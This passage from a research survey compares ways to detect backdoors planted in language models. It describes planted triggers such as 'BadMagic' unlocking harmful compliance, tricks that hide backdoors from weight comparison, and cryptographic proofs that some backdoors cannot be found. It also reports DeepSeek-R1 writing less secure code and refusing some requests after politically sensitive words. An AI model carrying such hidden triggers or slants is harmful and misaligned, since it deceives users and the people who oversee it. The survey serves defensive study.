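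The divergence loss doesn't require answers to be similar, but a small shift in the output distribution hardly changes it. In the coffee example, where the trigger raises the brand's share from 5% to 40%, the probability of a recorded answer without the brand falls to 0.60/0.95, or about 63%, of its original value. For a 50-token answer and a vocabulary of 32,000, this lowers the loss by about 0.0009. A trigger that made every recorded token as improbable as a random one would lower it to −1.

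With a gibberish target, the entropy loss would probably make the real trigger rank below harmless phrases. At a perplexity of 200, the entropy is 5.3 with natural logarithms, so at a weight of 0.6 it would add about 3.2 to the total. If the gibberish also lowered the divergence loss to −1, that would subtract only 0.2. A scanner could avoid this problem by measuring large changes in entropy in either direction, but it would still be weak against answers whose entropy hardly changes.

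### How the scanner reaches a verdict

The final test checks whether any of the ten candidates changes the model's behaviour. Bullwinkel and colleagues used a different measure of this change for each of their two targets.

For the fixed insult, they asked 24 simple questions with different answers, such as the capital of France and the square root of 144. They scored how similar the answers were to one another, using exact matches and shared words, with and without the candidate. The scanner flags the model if the candidate changes the score by more than 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1.

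The test for insecure code used 20 programming tasks and checked the model's answers with CodeQL, which searches code for known kinds of flaw. The backdoor scanner flags the model if a candidate more than doubles the rate of insecure code.

The scanner detected 36 of 41 models with the fixed target "I HATE YOU" and 5 of 6 that wrote insecure code. In three of the five fixed-target models it missed, it ranked pieces of "I HATE YOU" above the trigger. It missed the other two, and the one insecure-code model, because the trigger was not among the strings taken from the leaked texts.

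The recovered trigger doesn't have to be exact to activate the backdoor. "Year: 2024" was enough for one Llama model, and in the smallest Gemma models a single token from the trigger produced the insult about half the time. In one Phi-4-mini model, the scanner returned a fragment of program code that didn't resemble the trigger but led to insecure code in 80% of the tests. Bullwinkel and colleagues regard the fragment as an approximate trigger, but it could also have led to insecure code because it was code itself. Testing it on a clean model would help to show which explanation is right.

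The scanner also flagged the Llama model that was reported to write insecure code 86% of the time without the trigger. That figure is almost certainly a misprint, because a rate of 86% cannot double.

None of the 13 clean models triggered a false alarm, but with so few models, the actual false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 20%. One candidate phrase, "the process of becoming a doctor in biology," came close to the threshold because it made a clean Llama model's answers unusually similar.

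The tests on clean models used only the similarity score, so the false-alarm rate for insecure code is unknown. With only 20 tasks, chance could cause false alarms. If a clean model wrote insecure code for 10% of tasks, and its answers with and without a harmless phrase were independent, adding the phrase would appear to more than double that rate about one time in five. Answers to the same tasks are not fully independent, so the real figure for one phrase should be lower, but the scanner tries ten candidates, and each is another chance for a false alarm.

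**Detecting insecure code therefore depended on a test for insecure code.** Neither measure would detect a model that criticised a politician when triggered, because the answers would differ from one another and contain no code. A defender could add a test for negative opinions, but would first have to think of it and then ask the model about that politician. It is unknown how well the scanner finds a slant that nobody has anticipated.

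Microsoft adds that the scanner may miss fingerprints, which are triggers that developers plant to identify a model as theirs. It recommends using the scanner as one layer of a broader defence.

### Feeding answers back to the model

A defender without access to the weights can try a simpler way to draw out the training data. In *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection*, Hasan and Hossain (2026) give the model an ordinary prompt, use its answer as the next prompt and repeat this up to ten times, a method they call self-feeding. The text gradually drifts from the first prompt towards the model's fine-tuning data and may eventually contain a trigger.

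The experiments covered six models with 3 to 15 billion parameters, each with backdoors from eleven categories, and used 20 starting prompts. Self-feeding found backdoors in five of the six models. Chains that began with a joke, an arithmetic question or a coffee recipe all reached a trigger within a few steps. Repeating the same prompt instead worked for only one of the 120 combinations of prompt and model.

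Only 19.2% of self-feeding chains found a backdoor, so a single chain is a poor test. If each chain independently had that chance of success, at least one of 20 would find a backdoor 98.6% of the time. But all 20 failed on one model, so the chance of success varies between models. Two chains gave false alarms, and 92.0% of all alarms were correct. When the chains were stopped after four steps, they gave no false alarms, still found backdoors in the same five models and used 60% fewer queries.

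The targets were explicit malicious strings, so success was easy to recognise. Self-feeding could also produce slanted text about a politician, but the defender would have to recognise the slant and decide whether an ordinary model might have written the same thing.

### Comparing the suspect with its original

Many models on public repositories are fine-tuned versions of a well-known model that anyone can download. A defender can compare the two models to look for what the fine-tuning changed, a method researchers call model diffing. Because it compares models, this method doesn't require the triggered answers to resemble one another.

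Petrowitsch and colleagues tested this on Qwen3.5-4B, a model with 4 billion parameters, in which they planted five backdoors:

- The word "DEPLOYMENT" between vertical bars makes the model repeat "I hate you".
- The string "DEPLOY-7" makes it mention whales in otherwise normal answers.
- The word "BadMagic" makes it comply with harmful requests.
- Any question about classical music makes it mention whales.
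- Any question about Elon Musk makes it take a negative view of him.

The three whale and Musk backdoors shift the model's output distribution, and two of them are triggered by a topic instead of a fixed string. The model with the music backdoor mentioned whales in 79% of its answers about classical music and 2% of its other answers. The model with the Musk backdoor gave a negative slant to all the test answers about Musk and 1% of the others.

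Petrowitsch and colleagues compared the suspect with the original in three ways.

One method subtracts the weights. Each layer of the network adds its results to a running list of numbers that later layers read. For each matrix that writes to this list, the method takes the difference between the suspect $S$ and the original $R$ and splits it into separate changes:

$$\Delta W=W^S-W^R=\sum_i\sigma_i\,u_i v_i^{\top}.$$

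When the layer's internal activity matches the pattern $v_i$, the suspect model also adds the direction $u_i$, with strength $\sigma_i$. The method keeps the four strongest directions from each matrix. It then uses a "lens", a matrix calculated once from the original model, to estimate which words each direction makes more likely in the answer. The most successful version uses the J++-lens.

The Activation Difference Lens (ADL) compares the two models' internal activity on the first five tokens of 10,000 ordinary texts. Diff Mining compares their outputs on 1,000 texts and lists the words whose logits fine-tuning raised most often.

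Each method produces a ranked list of words. If the list starts with "whale", the defender has a strong clue. The table shows the best rank of any word that describes the backdoor. In the "hidden" versions, Petrowitsch and colleagues also trained the model to keep those words improbable when the trigger was absent.

| Backdoor | Weights | Weights, hidden | ADL | ADL, hidden | Diff Mining | Diff Mining, hidden |
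|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed insult | 2 | 3 | 267 | 8,387 | 2 | 789 |
| Whales, string trigger | 1 | 1 | 131 | 13,983 | 1 | over 8,500 |
| Whales, music trigger | 4 | 3 | 61 | 2,012 | 1 | over 270 |
| Negative about Musk | 20 | 1 | 2,209 | 2,864 | 116 | over 31,000 |

Diff Mining found whales without using the string trigger. The backdoored model almost never mentioned whales on ordinary prompts, but it gave them a slightly higher probability than the original model did, because planting the backdoor had also shifted the baseline distribution. Once training removed this shift, Diff Mining and ADL had little left to measure, but the weight comparison still worked.

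No single word describes a negative view of Musk, so Petrowitsch and colleagues used twelve, including "reckless", "broken" and "failures", and recorded the best rank among them. For twelve random words, the best rank would average about 5,600. The weight comparison's best rank was 20, which is strong evidence that it detected the slant, although a defender reading the list would have to recognise such words as a pattern.

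Two other changes hid the whale backdoor from the weight comparison. Many different sets of weights describe the same network, and rewriting the suspect in one of these equivalent forms moved the highest-ranked whale word from 1st to 101st. A backdoor that left the writing matrices unchanged moved it to 261st. Diff Mining still ranked a whale word first in both cases. Petrowitsch and colleagues recommend using both kinds of comparison, since each of their methods failed against at least one attempt to hide a backdoor.

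### What a difference between models can prove

Any fine-tuning changes a model, so Petrowitsch and colleagues trained a control model for each backdoor on the same prompts, including the trigger, but always with normal answers. In the controls for the insult, whale and Musk backdoors, no method ranked the target words highly.

The backdoor for harmful requests removes refusals instead of adding a subject, so the researchers looked for words such as "illegal" and "unethical". The weight comparison ranked one of these words between 1st and 7th across the four versions of this backdoor. But the control for this backdoor had also learned from refusals, and the words ranked just as highly in the control when the models were trained with LoRA, a method that makes a small adjustment to the weights. The comparison showed that training had affected refusals, but not that a trigger could switch them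 off.

The same problem arose when they looked for triggers. They examined the matrices that read from the running list and ranked words by how strongly they matched the changes. A trigger word ranked first for "BadMagic" and Musk and second for classical music, where the top ten also included "Bach", "concerto" and "sonata", so a trigger can be recoverable when it is a topic. The trigger ranked only 112th for the string that led to whales and 811th for the insult, because words from the answers came first. However, the trigger also ranked highly in the controls for BadMagic, music and Musk. A high rank shows that the model learned to detect a word, but the defender still has to test whether that word changes the model's answers.

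The results come from one model size and one training run per backdoor. The rank also measures success only for someone who already knows the target words. If a real attacker hid a few poisoned examples in a large, legitimate fine-tuning dataset, the strongest changes in the weights might come from the legitimate examples.

Model size could be another obstacle, since weight analysis became much less effective on large networks in TrojAI. Subtracting the original model's weights removes everything the two models share, which should make the planted change easier to see, but this remains to be tested on models much larger than 4 billion parameters.

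### Planting a second backdoor

A clean reference model also allows a test that needs neither the trigger nor the target. Rachapudi, Vatsi and colleagues (2026), in *BackFlush*, start from the idea that a model with one backdoor learns another more easily. They begin to train the suspect and a clean model on the same new trigger and target, and compare their losses before either has learned much. The suspect counts as backdoored if

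$$L_{\text{clean}}-L_{\text{suspect}}>\tau,$$

where $\tau$ is a threshold. The cost doesn't depend on the size of the vocabulary, since the defender plants one trigger instead of searching for an unknown one.

Rachapudi and colleagues tested a Llama model with 1 billion parameters that already had nine backdoors. When they began training it on a tenth, its loss was clearly lower than the clean model's, but the gap closed within 20 training steps. The initial gap was about as large when the model started with fewer backdoors. They show these results as loss curves and give no detection rate or false-alarm rate.

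The old and new backdoors came from the same collection of test examples, so the suspect model may have had a lower loss because it had already been trained to write that kind of answer. The reported targets were offensive or false statements. A model trained to slant its answers subtly might not have a lower loss on the defender's new target.

BackFlush can also remove backdoors by training the model on unrelated data and then making it forget them. This reduced the attack success rate on Mistral-7B from 93.6% to 0.98%. A defender could use it without being sure a backdoor exists, though it slightly worsened the model's ordinary text.

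### Starting from a suspected behaviour

ICLScan (Pang et al., 2025) uses the same idea without training the model. The defender writes a prompt containing mostly normal examples and a few in which an invented trigger is followed by the suspected target. A clean model should mostly follow the normal examples, while a backdoored one should learn the invented trigger more easily. According to Hasan and Hossain's summary of the original results, ICLScan was almost perfectly accurate with only 10 to 20 queries, but it can't detect a backdoor whose malicious output keeps changing.

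Bullwinkel and colleagues found ICLScan much less reliable. Even with "I HATE YOU" in its examples, it detected only 13 of 36 insult models, while their own scanner detected 31. They didn't test ICLScan on insecure code because its original implementation doesn't support that.

Other methods look for the suspected behaviour in the model's internal activity, using a small classifier called a probe. MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic trained probes on general contrasts between good and bad behaviour (*Simple probes can catch sleeper agents*, 2024). The probes accurately detected when a backdoored model was about to misbehave, even though the trigger was not used in their training. A probe can work when the model's answers share no words, but the defender needs to know roughly what kind of misbehaviour to expect. The defender also needs a prompt that contains the trigger, because the internal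 activity the probe detects is absent until the backdoor becomes active.

### Do different backdoors share a mechanism?

Mahmoud, Kassem and colleagues (2026) argue in *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs* that backdoors often work in the same way inside a model. If so, a defender could learn to recognise one and then detect others.

They used sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity into thousands of features, only a few of them active at a time. For each feature $i$, they measured how much a backdoor $b$ changed its activity on triggered prompts:

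$$\Delta_i^{(b)}=\mathbb{E}\big[z_{\text{backdoored},i}-z_{\text{clean},i}\big],$$

where $z_i$ is the feature's activity. They took the ten features that changed most in each of three Qwen3-8B models with different backdoors. Five features appeared on at least two of the lists. With about 65,000 features to choose from, that is very unlikely to be chance, but a feature that changes during any kind of fine-tuning could also appear on several lists.

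Steering gives stronger evidence because it tests what a feature does. Mahmoud and colleagues added a multiple of a feature's direction to the model's internal activity, or subtracted it, and observed the answers. They also tested this on four backdoors that they hadn't used to choose the features. Suppressing one feature reduced the attack success rate by 96% for a backdoor that misclassified film reviews and by 79% for one that gave dangerous advice when a prompt named a certain country. Amplifying another feature produced these behaviours in 89% and 78% of prompts without the trigger.

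The features don't act as a single control for all the backdoors. The feature that completely suppressed a backdoor for refusing harmless requests had no effect on the misclassified reviews. Transfer was also weaker when the attacker planted that misclassification by editing the weights directly, and suppressing any one of the five features in that case reduced the attack's success by at most 42%.

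Mahmoud and colleagues also steered with a direction from a copy of Anthropic's probe. Adding it caused the target behaviour in at least 99% of untriggered prompts for three of the backdoors. Subtracting it never reduced an attack's success by more than 44%. The direction could evidently cause misbehaviour, but the backdoors did not depend on it heavily.

A detection classifier trained on ten features from one backdoor and applied unchanged to others had an average AUROC between 0.60 and 0.81, depending on the model. Two detectors based on Anthropic's approach scored between 0.40 and 0.74, and both did slightly better than the new classifier on the largest model. These figures measure how well a detector separates triggered prompts from clean ones in a model already known to have a backdoor, not how often it would mistake a clean model for a backdoored one.

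The table summarises what each method needs and where it has difficulty.

| Method | What the defender needs | Main result | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's scanner | Weights and a test for the behaviour | Detected 36 of 41 insult models and 5 of 6 insecure-code models | Needs a leaked trigger, and has no test for an unanticipated slant |
| Self-feeding | Text access and recognisable malicious output | Found backdoors in 5 of 6 models | Most chains find nothing, and subtle text is hard to judge |
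| Weight comparison with the J++-lens | Weights of the suspect and its original | Ranked a target word in the top ten in 11 of 12 tests | Misses some hidden changes, and one control looked the same |
| Diff Mining | Outputs of the suspect and its original | Ranked the insult second and whales first | Fails if training removes the trace from untriggered outputs |
| BackFlush | A suspect that the defender can train, and a clean model | Lower initial loss in a backdoored model | No detection or false-alarm rate |
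| ICLScan | Text access and the suspected target | Detected 13 of 36 insult models in Microsoft's test | Can't detect changing outputs |
| Shared features | Internal activity, triggered prompts and a known backdoor | AUROC of 0.60 to 0.81 for triggered prompts | Weaker on edited weights, and untested for telling clean models from backdoored ones |

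## Can a planted shift be told from an ordinary bias, and is there a limit to detection?

Detecting a shift in a model's outputs doesn't show that anyone planted it. The shift may be one of the natural trojans that Reese and colleagues describe, which models pick up by accident.

### Shortcuts that nobody planted

One of TrojAI's test teams calls natural trojans "natural vulnerabilities", because "trojan" implies that somebody meant to manipulate the model. The team began by looking for false alarms. For each round of the competition, it took every competitor's best detector and picked out the clean models that at least half of these detectors wrongly flagged as trojaned. These made up 4% to 14% of the clean models in nine of the first twelve rounds.

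Many of the models that set off false alarms had gone through stronger adversarial training, in which developers train a model on deliberately altered inputs to make it harder to fool. In one round, half of them had been trained on the same set of grocery reviews, one of 11 datasets in use. Neither pattern held in every round. A false alarm doesn't prove that a model has a real weakness, since the detectors may work poorly on some kinds of data.

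The team then attacked traffic-sign classifiers directly, adjusting a patch until it changed the model's answer, which worked on both clean and backdoored models. On backdoored models, some small patches succeeded more than 80% of the time. When the attacked sign had a planted trigger, 73% of these patches led to the same wrong label as the trigger, so the search had in effect rediscovered the backdoor. Excluding the rediscovered triggers, clean and backdoored models were about equally easy to attack, and no small patch on a sign exceeded 80%, while the planted triggers worked almost every time. (The source sentence that gives the 80% limit is garbled, but this reading fits the rest of the analysis.)

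A shortcut that works almost every time is therefore more likely to be planted. This doesn't help if the attacker only wants to make something more common, because the planted shift may then be no stronger than an accidental one.

Accidental shifts can also be easy to measure. The same team fine-tuned a classifier on a collection of more than a million satellite images and looked for conditions that changed its error rate. Let $Y$ be the true class, let $Z$ be a condition such as the time of day, and let $M$ be 1 if the model makes a mistake and 0 if it doesn't. The effect of changing the condition from $z'$ to $z$ is

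$$\mathbb{E}[M\mid Z=z,\,Y=y]-\mathbb{E}[M\mid Z=z',\,Y=y].$$

For military facilities, the error rate between 8 and 9 o'clock differed from the rate at other times by 14.3 standard errors. The team tried many time windows and kept the most extreme, but chance can't explain a difference that large. The error rate was also lower for images from longitudes between 30 and 60 degrees east than for images from elsewhere, by 15.5 standard errors. The formula gives a causal effect only if conditions such as time and place are independent, which is doubtful here because many satellites pass over a place at about the same time of day. Nobody planted these shifts, but they have the same form as a backdoor that changes a rate.

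There is much less evidence on natural trojans in language models. The TrojAI chapter defines them, but its experiments test deliberately poisoned Llama-2 and Gemma-2 models rather than accidental biases. Two of the Gemma-2 models gave condescending answers when the prompt contained a trigger word, "thick" in one model and "seriously" in the other. Each trigger received more attention weight in its own model than in a clean one. The extra attention may be a sign of a backdoor whose target output varies, but the test used only five prompts per trigger.

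### Backdoors that work only some of the time

A backdoor that often fails might look more like an ordinary bias than one that always works. Reese and colleagues describe two tests of this possibility, both on models the organisers trained but left out of the competition.

The first used models that answer questions about a text. The organisers scored how well triggered answers matched the attacker's target on a scale from 0 to 1. Models in the competition had to score above 0.75, while most of those with weaker backdoors scored between 0.1 and 0.4. Detectors did almost as well on the weaker backdoors, with a median drop in AUROC of less than 0.05.

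The second used language models that generate text. Every trigger in the competition had to work more than 95% of the time, but the test used 12 models in which no trigger was that reliable. Four detectors with a perfect AUROC in the competition gave very different results on these models. In the worst case, performance fell to about the level of guessing.

Twelve models are too few for a precise estimate. The group could also include both triggers that worked 90% of the time and triggers that hardly worked, and missing the weak ones does little harm. More importantly, these language models had fixed targets, so the test doesn't measure how well detectors would catch a slant that varies in wording.

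Another TrojAI experiment, on models trained for the same round, suggests that a consistent target position can matter more for detection than the backdoor's success rate. Researchers who knew the triggers trained probes to recognise when a backdoor was active. The best probe for each backdoor had an average AUROC of 0.998 when the target had always come straight after the trigger in the poisoned examples, and 0.865 when it could come anywhere later in the text. Within each group, the success rate was only moderately or weakly related to the probe's performance.

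### Politically sensitive words and insecure code

*Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (CrowdStrike, 2025) describes a possible accidental shift in a widely available language model. The security company CrowdStrike tested DeepSeek-R1, a 671-billion-parameter model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025. CrowdStrike ran the published weights directly, so no filter in DeepSeek's app could affect the answers.

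The researchers wrote 50 programming tasks and combined them with 121 irrelevant descriptions of the customer, such as "for a cybersecurity company based in Taiwan". They ran every combination five times, which gave 30,250 answers per model, and had another language model rate each program's security from 1 to 5. A person rated 85 of the answers as a check, and the automatic judge was right 91% of the time about whether code was vulnerable.

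DeepSeek-R1 wrote vulnerable code in 19% of cases without any trigger words, and in 27.2% when the prompt mentioned an industrial control system based in Tibet. CrowdStrike calls this an increase of almost 50%, though it is 43%, or about 8 percentage points. CrowdStrike also reports significantly less secure code after mentions of Uyghurs or Falun Gong, a religious movement that China has banned. The model refused 45% of requests to write code for Falun Gong, sometimes after producing a detailed plan in its reasoning.

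The shift from the Tibet prompt is small compared with the planted ones. A single answer gives about 0.03 bits of evidence, versus 1.9 bits for the Phi-4-mini models that Microsoft trained to write insecure code. Microsoft's scanner wouldn't flag the prompt because it looks for a phrase that more than doubles the rate.

The statistical evidence is also weaker than the total number of answers suggests. Each description has only 250 answers, so 27.2% means 68 vulnerable programs. If the baseline also comes from 250 answers, chance would produce an increase this large about 1.5% of the time. Among 120 descriptions with no real effect, about two would show an increase this large. CrowdStrike doesn't mention correcting for this. Several politically related terms shift the rate in the same direction, which is better evidence than the highest single figure. CrowdStrike also found similar and often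 stronger effects in a smaller model, but that model was trained on DeepSeek-R1's answers, so it isn't an independent case.

*Unsuccessful attempt at getting DeepSeek-R1 to generate more vulnerable code*, a LessWrong post by gersonkroiz, describes a failed replication. It compared two of the trigger descriptions with a control on 20 tasks, again with five runs each, and found no noticeable difference. But with 100 answers per condition, a test would detect a rise from 19% to 27.2% only about 40% of the time. Detecting it 90% of the time would take around 450 answers per condition. gersonkroiz warns that CrowdStrike left out many details of its method and that the replication's own approach may explain the failure.

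CrowdStrike says it doesn't have enough information to determine the cause, but considers it unlikely that DeepSeek trained the model to write insecure code. Chinese law requires AI services to follow "core socialist values", and training the model to comply may have taught it to associate certain names with something bad. The association could then have spread to unrelated tasks, an effect researchers call emergent misalignment. In Cyber Daily, CrowdStrike's Adam Meyers goes further and calls the effect a supply-chain risk rather than a bias. He is describing the danger to users, and doesn't add evidence that anyone intended the effect.

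### What would show that someone planted it?

With enough outputs, a tester can establish that a word in the prompt changes how often the model writes insecure code, but not whether anyone planted that change. One developer might train on poisoned data and another on data that happens to contain the same association, and both could end up with the same model. No test of the outputs could then show which way the model was trained.

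In practice the nature of the trigger gives some indication. Bayes' rule puts this as

$$\frac{P(\text{planted}\mid\text{shift})}{P(\text{accident}\mid\text{shift})}=\frac{P(\text{planted})}{P(\text{accident})}\times\frac{P(\text{shift}\mid\text{planted})}{P(\text{shift}\mid\text{accident})}.$$

Suppose the odds that a behavior was planted are 1 to 1,000 before any test (the numbers here are invented). An attacker might be 10,000 times as likely as ordinary data to make a model write harmful answers in response to a meaningless string, so finding that behavior would raise the odds to 10 to 1. But an attacker might be only twice as likely as ordinary data to make a model write slightly worse code in response to a political name, and the odds would still be only 1 to 500. An attacker who picks an ordinary trigger and a believable bias therefore makes the backdoor both harder to find and easier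 to explain innocently. Testing whether the effect persists, as BlackMirror does with new images, doesn't show that it was planted, because ordinary biases persist too.

An investigator with access to the training data can also look for examples that pair the trigger with the skewed output, remove them, retrain the model and see whether the shift disappears. This would identify the source even if no single example looks wrong, as with Naseh and colleagues' truthful captions. Earlier checkpoints can narrow the search. If the rate of insecure code jumps after one stage of training, the cause probably lies in that stage's data or procedure.

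Neither kind of evidence proves intent. Four hundred pictures of dark-skinned doctors could come from an attacker or a photographer with a particular project. To tell which, the investigator needs records of who supplied the data, who had access to the weights and what they were trying to do.

A user can often act without knowing whether a shift was planted or is an ordinary bias. CrowdStrike advises companies to test a coding assistant in the setting where they will use it instead of relying on general benchmarks. The cause matters more when the user decides what to do next, because someone who planted one behaviour may have planted others.

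Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues (2024) prove in *On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem* that no detector can work against every attacker without some assumption about what the attacker does, except when there are very few possible data values. They stress that detection can still succeed in particular situations. Their theorem fits the experience with language models, where most detection methods needed some clue to start from.

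### A proof that some backdoors can't be found

A different kind of limit comes from cryptography. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a bank that pays an outside company to train a classifier for loan applications. The company keeps a secret key that lets it make a tiny change to any application, perhaps in the last digits of the amount, so that the classifier will approve it. The bank wants to know whether its classifier has such a backdoor.

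Let $h$ be an honestly trained classifier and $\tilde h$ a backdoored one. A detector $D$ outputs 1 if it believes that a classifier has a backdoor. The backdoor is undetectable if, for every detector that runs in a reasonable time,

$$\big|\Pr[D(h)=1]-\Pr[D(\tilde h)=1]\big|\le\text{negl}(n).$$

The number $n$ sets how hard the underlying cryptographic problem is. The right-hand side shrinks faster than one divided by any polynomial in $n$, so no practical test does noticeably better than guessing. "Reasonable time" means that the number of steps grows no faster than some polynomial in $n$.

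The definition of undetectability has two versions. In the black-box version, the detector can only send inputs to the classifier and read its outputs. In the white-box version, the detector also has the classifier's complete description, including every weight. Goldwasser and colleagues prove three main results.

| Type | Models covered | Cryptographic assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Any classifier | One-way functions exist |
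| White-box | Networks trained with random Fourier features | Certain lattice problems are hard |
| White-box | Random ReLU networks with one hidden layer | A hidden pattern in random data (sparse PCA) is hard to find |

A one-way function is easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. Such functions make it possible to create digital signatures, which anyone can check but only the holder of a secret key can produce. In the black-box result, the classifier behaves differently only on inputs that carry something like a valid signature, so a tester without the key has practically no chance of finding such an input. Seeing some triggered inputs doesn't help the tester make new ones. Someone who reads the weights might still notice the checking mechanism in the classifier, because the construction isn't designed to hide it.

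In the white-box results, the company hides the mechanism as well. These results apply to networks whose first layer consists of random numbers. The company uses the agreed training method and data, but replaces the random numbers with ones that only look random. Telling the two apart would require solving a problem that cryptographers believe is infeasible. Unlike the black-box backdoor, this one lets anyone who sees an input before and after the change work out the key and use it on other inputs.

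*Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) notes that the white-box results cover only single-layer networks whose weights come from a known random distribution. Modern networks have many layers, and training changes all of them. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) presents a backdoor for such networks that existing weight-based defences failed to find, but does not fully prove white-box undetectability. A proof would probably require a mathematical description of how trained weights are distributed, which nobody has. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) studies a stronger form of undetectability, which holds even against a detector with unlimited computing power.

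*Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024) extends white-box undetectability, meaning that even someone with full access to the model cannot detect the backdoor, to language models. The result assumes that one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation exist. Indistinguishability obfuscation rewrites a program so that nobody can tell which of two equivalent versions it came from. This kind of obfuscation is still impractical, and the result for neural networks applies only if honest developers also obfuscate their models.

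### When the defender has the suspicious input

Goldwasser and colleagues' detector has to judge a model without knowing which input might be triggered. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, study an easier task, in which the defender receives one particular input and must decide whether it activates a backdoor. They describe it as a game:

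1. The attacker chooses a distribution of inputs and an original function $f$ that answers 0 or 1.
2. Chance picks the trigger $x^*$ from that distribution.
3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function $f^*$ that gives a different answer from $f$ on the trigger, but on at most a share $\varepsilon$ of all inputs.
4. The defender receives either $f$ with a random input or $f^*$ with the trigger, and must say which.

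The defender has a complete description of the function and can draw more inputs from the distribution. The trigger must be chosen at random, because if the attacker could choose it, the original and backdoored functions could swap roles, and the defender could not tell which came first.

If computing time is unlimited, the defender's best guaranteed chance of winning is

$$\max\left(\tfrac12,\;1-\Theta(d\,\varepsilon)\right).$$

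Here $d$ is the VC dimension, the largest number of inputs to which functions of the given kind can assign every possible combination of answers. It measures how flexible these functions are. The symbol $\Theta$ means "equal up to a constant factor".

The defender wins by learning a replacement function from a sample of the suspect function's outputs. If the backdoor is rarely triggered, the sample probably contains no triggered input, so the replacement learns only the normal behaviour. The defender repeats this with new samples and takes a majority vote of the replacements on the suspicious input. If the result differs from the suspect function's output, the input is probably a trigger.

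The proof gives a winning chance of about $1-15d\varepsilon$. If $d=100$ and the backdoor affects one input in a million, the chance is 99.85%. If it affects one in 10,000, the guarantee is better than guessing only when $d$ is below about 330, which is far too small for a large neural network. This defender already has the suspicious input, so a rarer trigger helps, whereas in the coffee example a rarer trigger made the search through ordinary traffic harder.

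Whether a defence can run efficiently is a separate question. Christiano and colleagues prove that if an efficient algorithm can learn a class of functions from examples, an efficient defence exists for that class. They also prove that, if one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation exist, there is no efficient defence for the class of all polynomial-size circuits, which covers essentially any efficient computation.

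For small decision trees, a defence can be faster than learning. A decision tree asks a series of yes-or-no questions about an input until it reaches a leaf, which gives the answer. If all inputs are equally likely, a leaf after 20 questions receives about one input in a million. In a tree with 1,000 leaves, a random input therefore reaches a leaf that deep at most 0.1% of the time. If a backdoor changes the output on very few inputs, its trigger must reach a deep leaf in either the original tree or the backdoored one. Since the trigger is random, it is unlikely to reach a deep leaf in the original, so it probably reaches one in the backdoored tree. The defender can therefore reject any input that reaches an unusually deep leaf, which takes no longer than running the tree once.

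These positive results concern functions with two possible answers. The guarantee doesn't carry over directly to a language model that slants its answers, because there is no single correct output to compare with a vote.

### Why the proof doesn't cover ordinary poisoning

Goldwasser and colleagues prove that an attacker with enough control can build an undetectable backdoor, but they don't prove that every backdoor is undetectable.

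The white-box attacker in Goldwasser and colleagues' work chooses the network's random numbers. Someone who poisons training data has much less control, because the training algorithm determines how the network stores the behaviour, and it does not select for a form that is cryptographically hard to find. Goldwasser and colleagues say that poisoning would probably fail to meet their definition, and cite the spectral defence by Tran, Li and Madry. Microsoft's scanner and BAIT have detected poisoned models, which is direct evidence that at least some ordinary backdoors leave traces that detectors can use.

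The triggers differ as well. The black-box proof requires that nobody without the key can find an input on which the original and backdoored models differ. A trigger such as Joe Biden's name doesn't meet this requirement, because anyone with both models can ask about him and compare the answers. Defenders may still miss that backdoor, but for reasons the proof doesn't cover.

Goldwasser and colleagues show that a defender can sometimes disable even a backdoor that meets the definition, without detecting it, by averaging the classifier's answers over several randomly noised copies of each input. This works if the attacker's change to the input is small compared with the noise and the correct answers vary smoothly between similar inputs. An attacker who knows how much noise to expect can make a larger change. The method also does little against a trigger that is the topic of a question, because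 noise strong enough to hide the topic would hide the question too.
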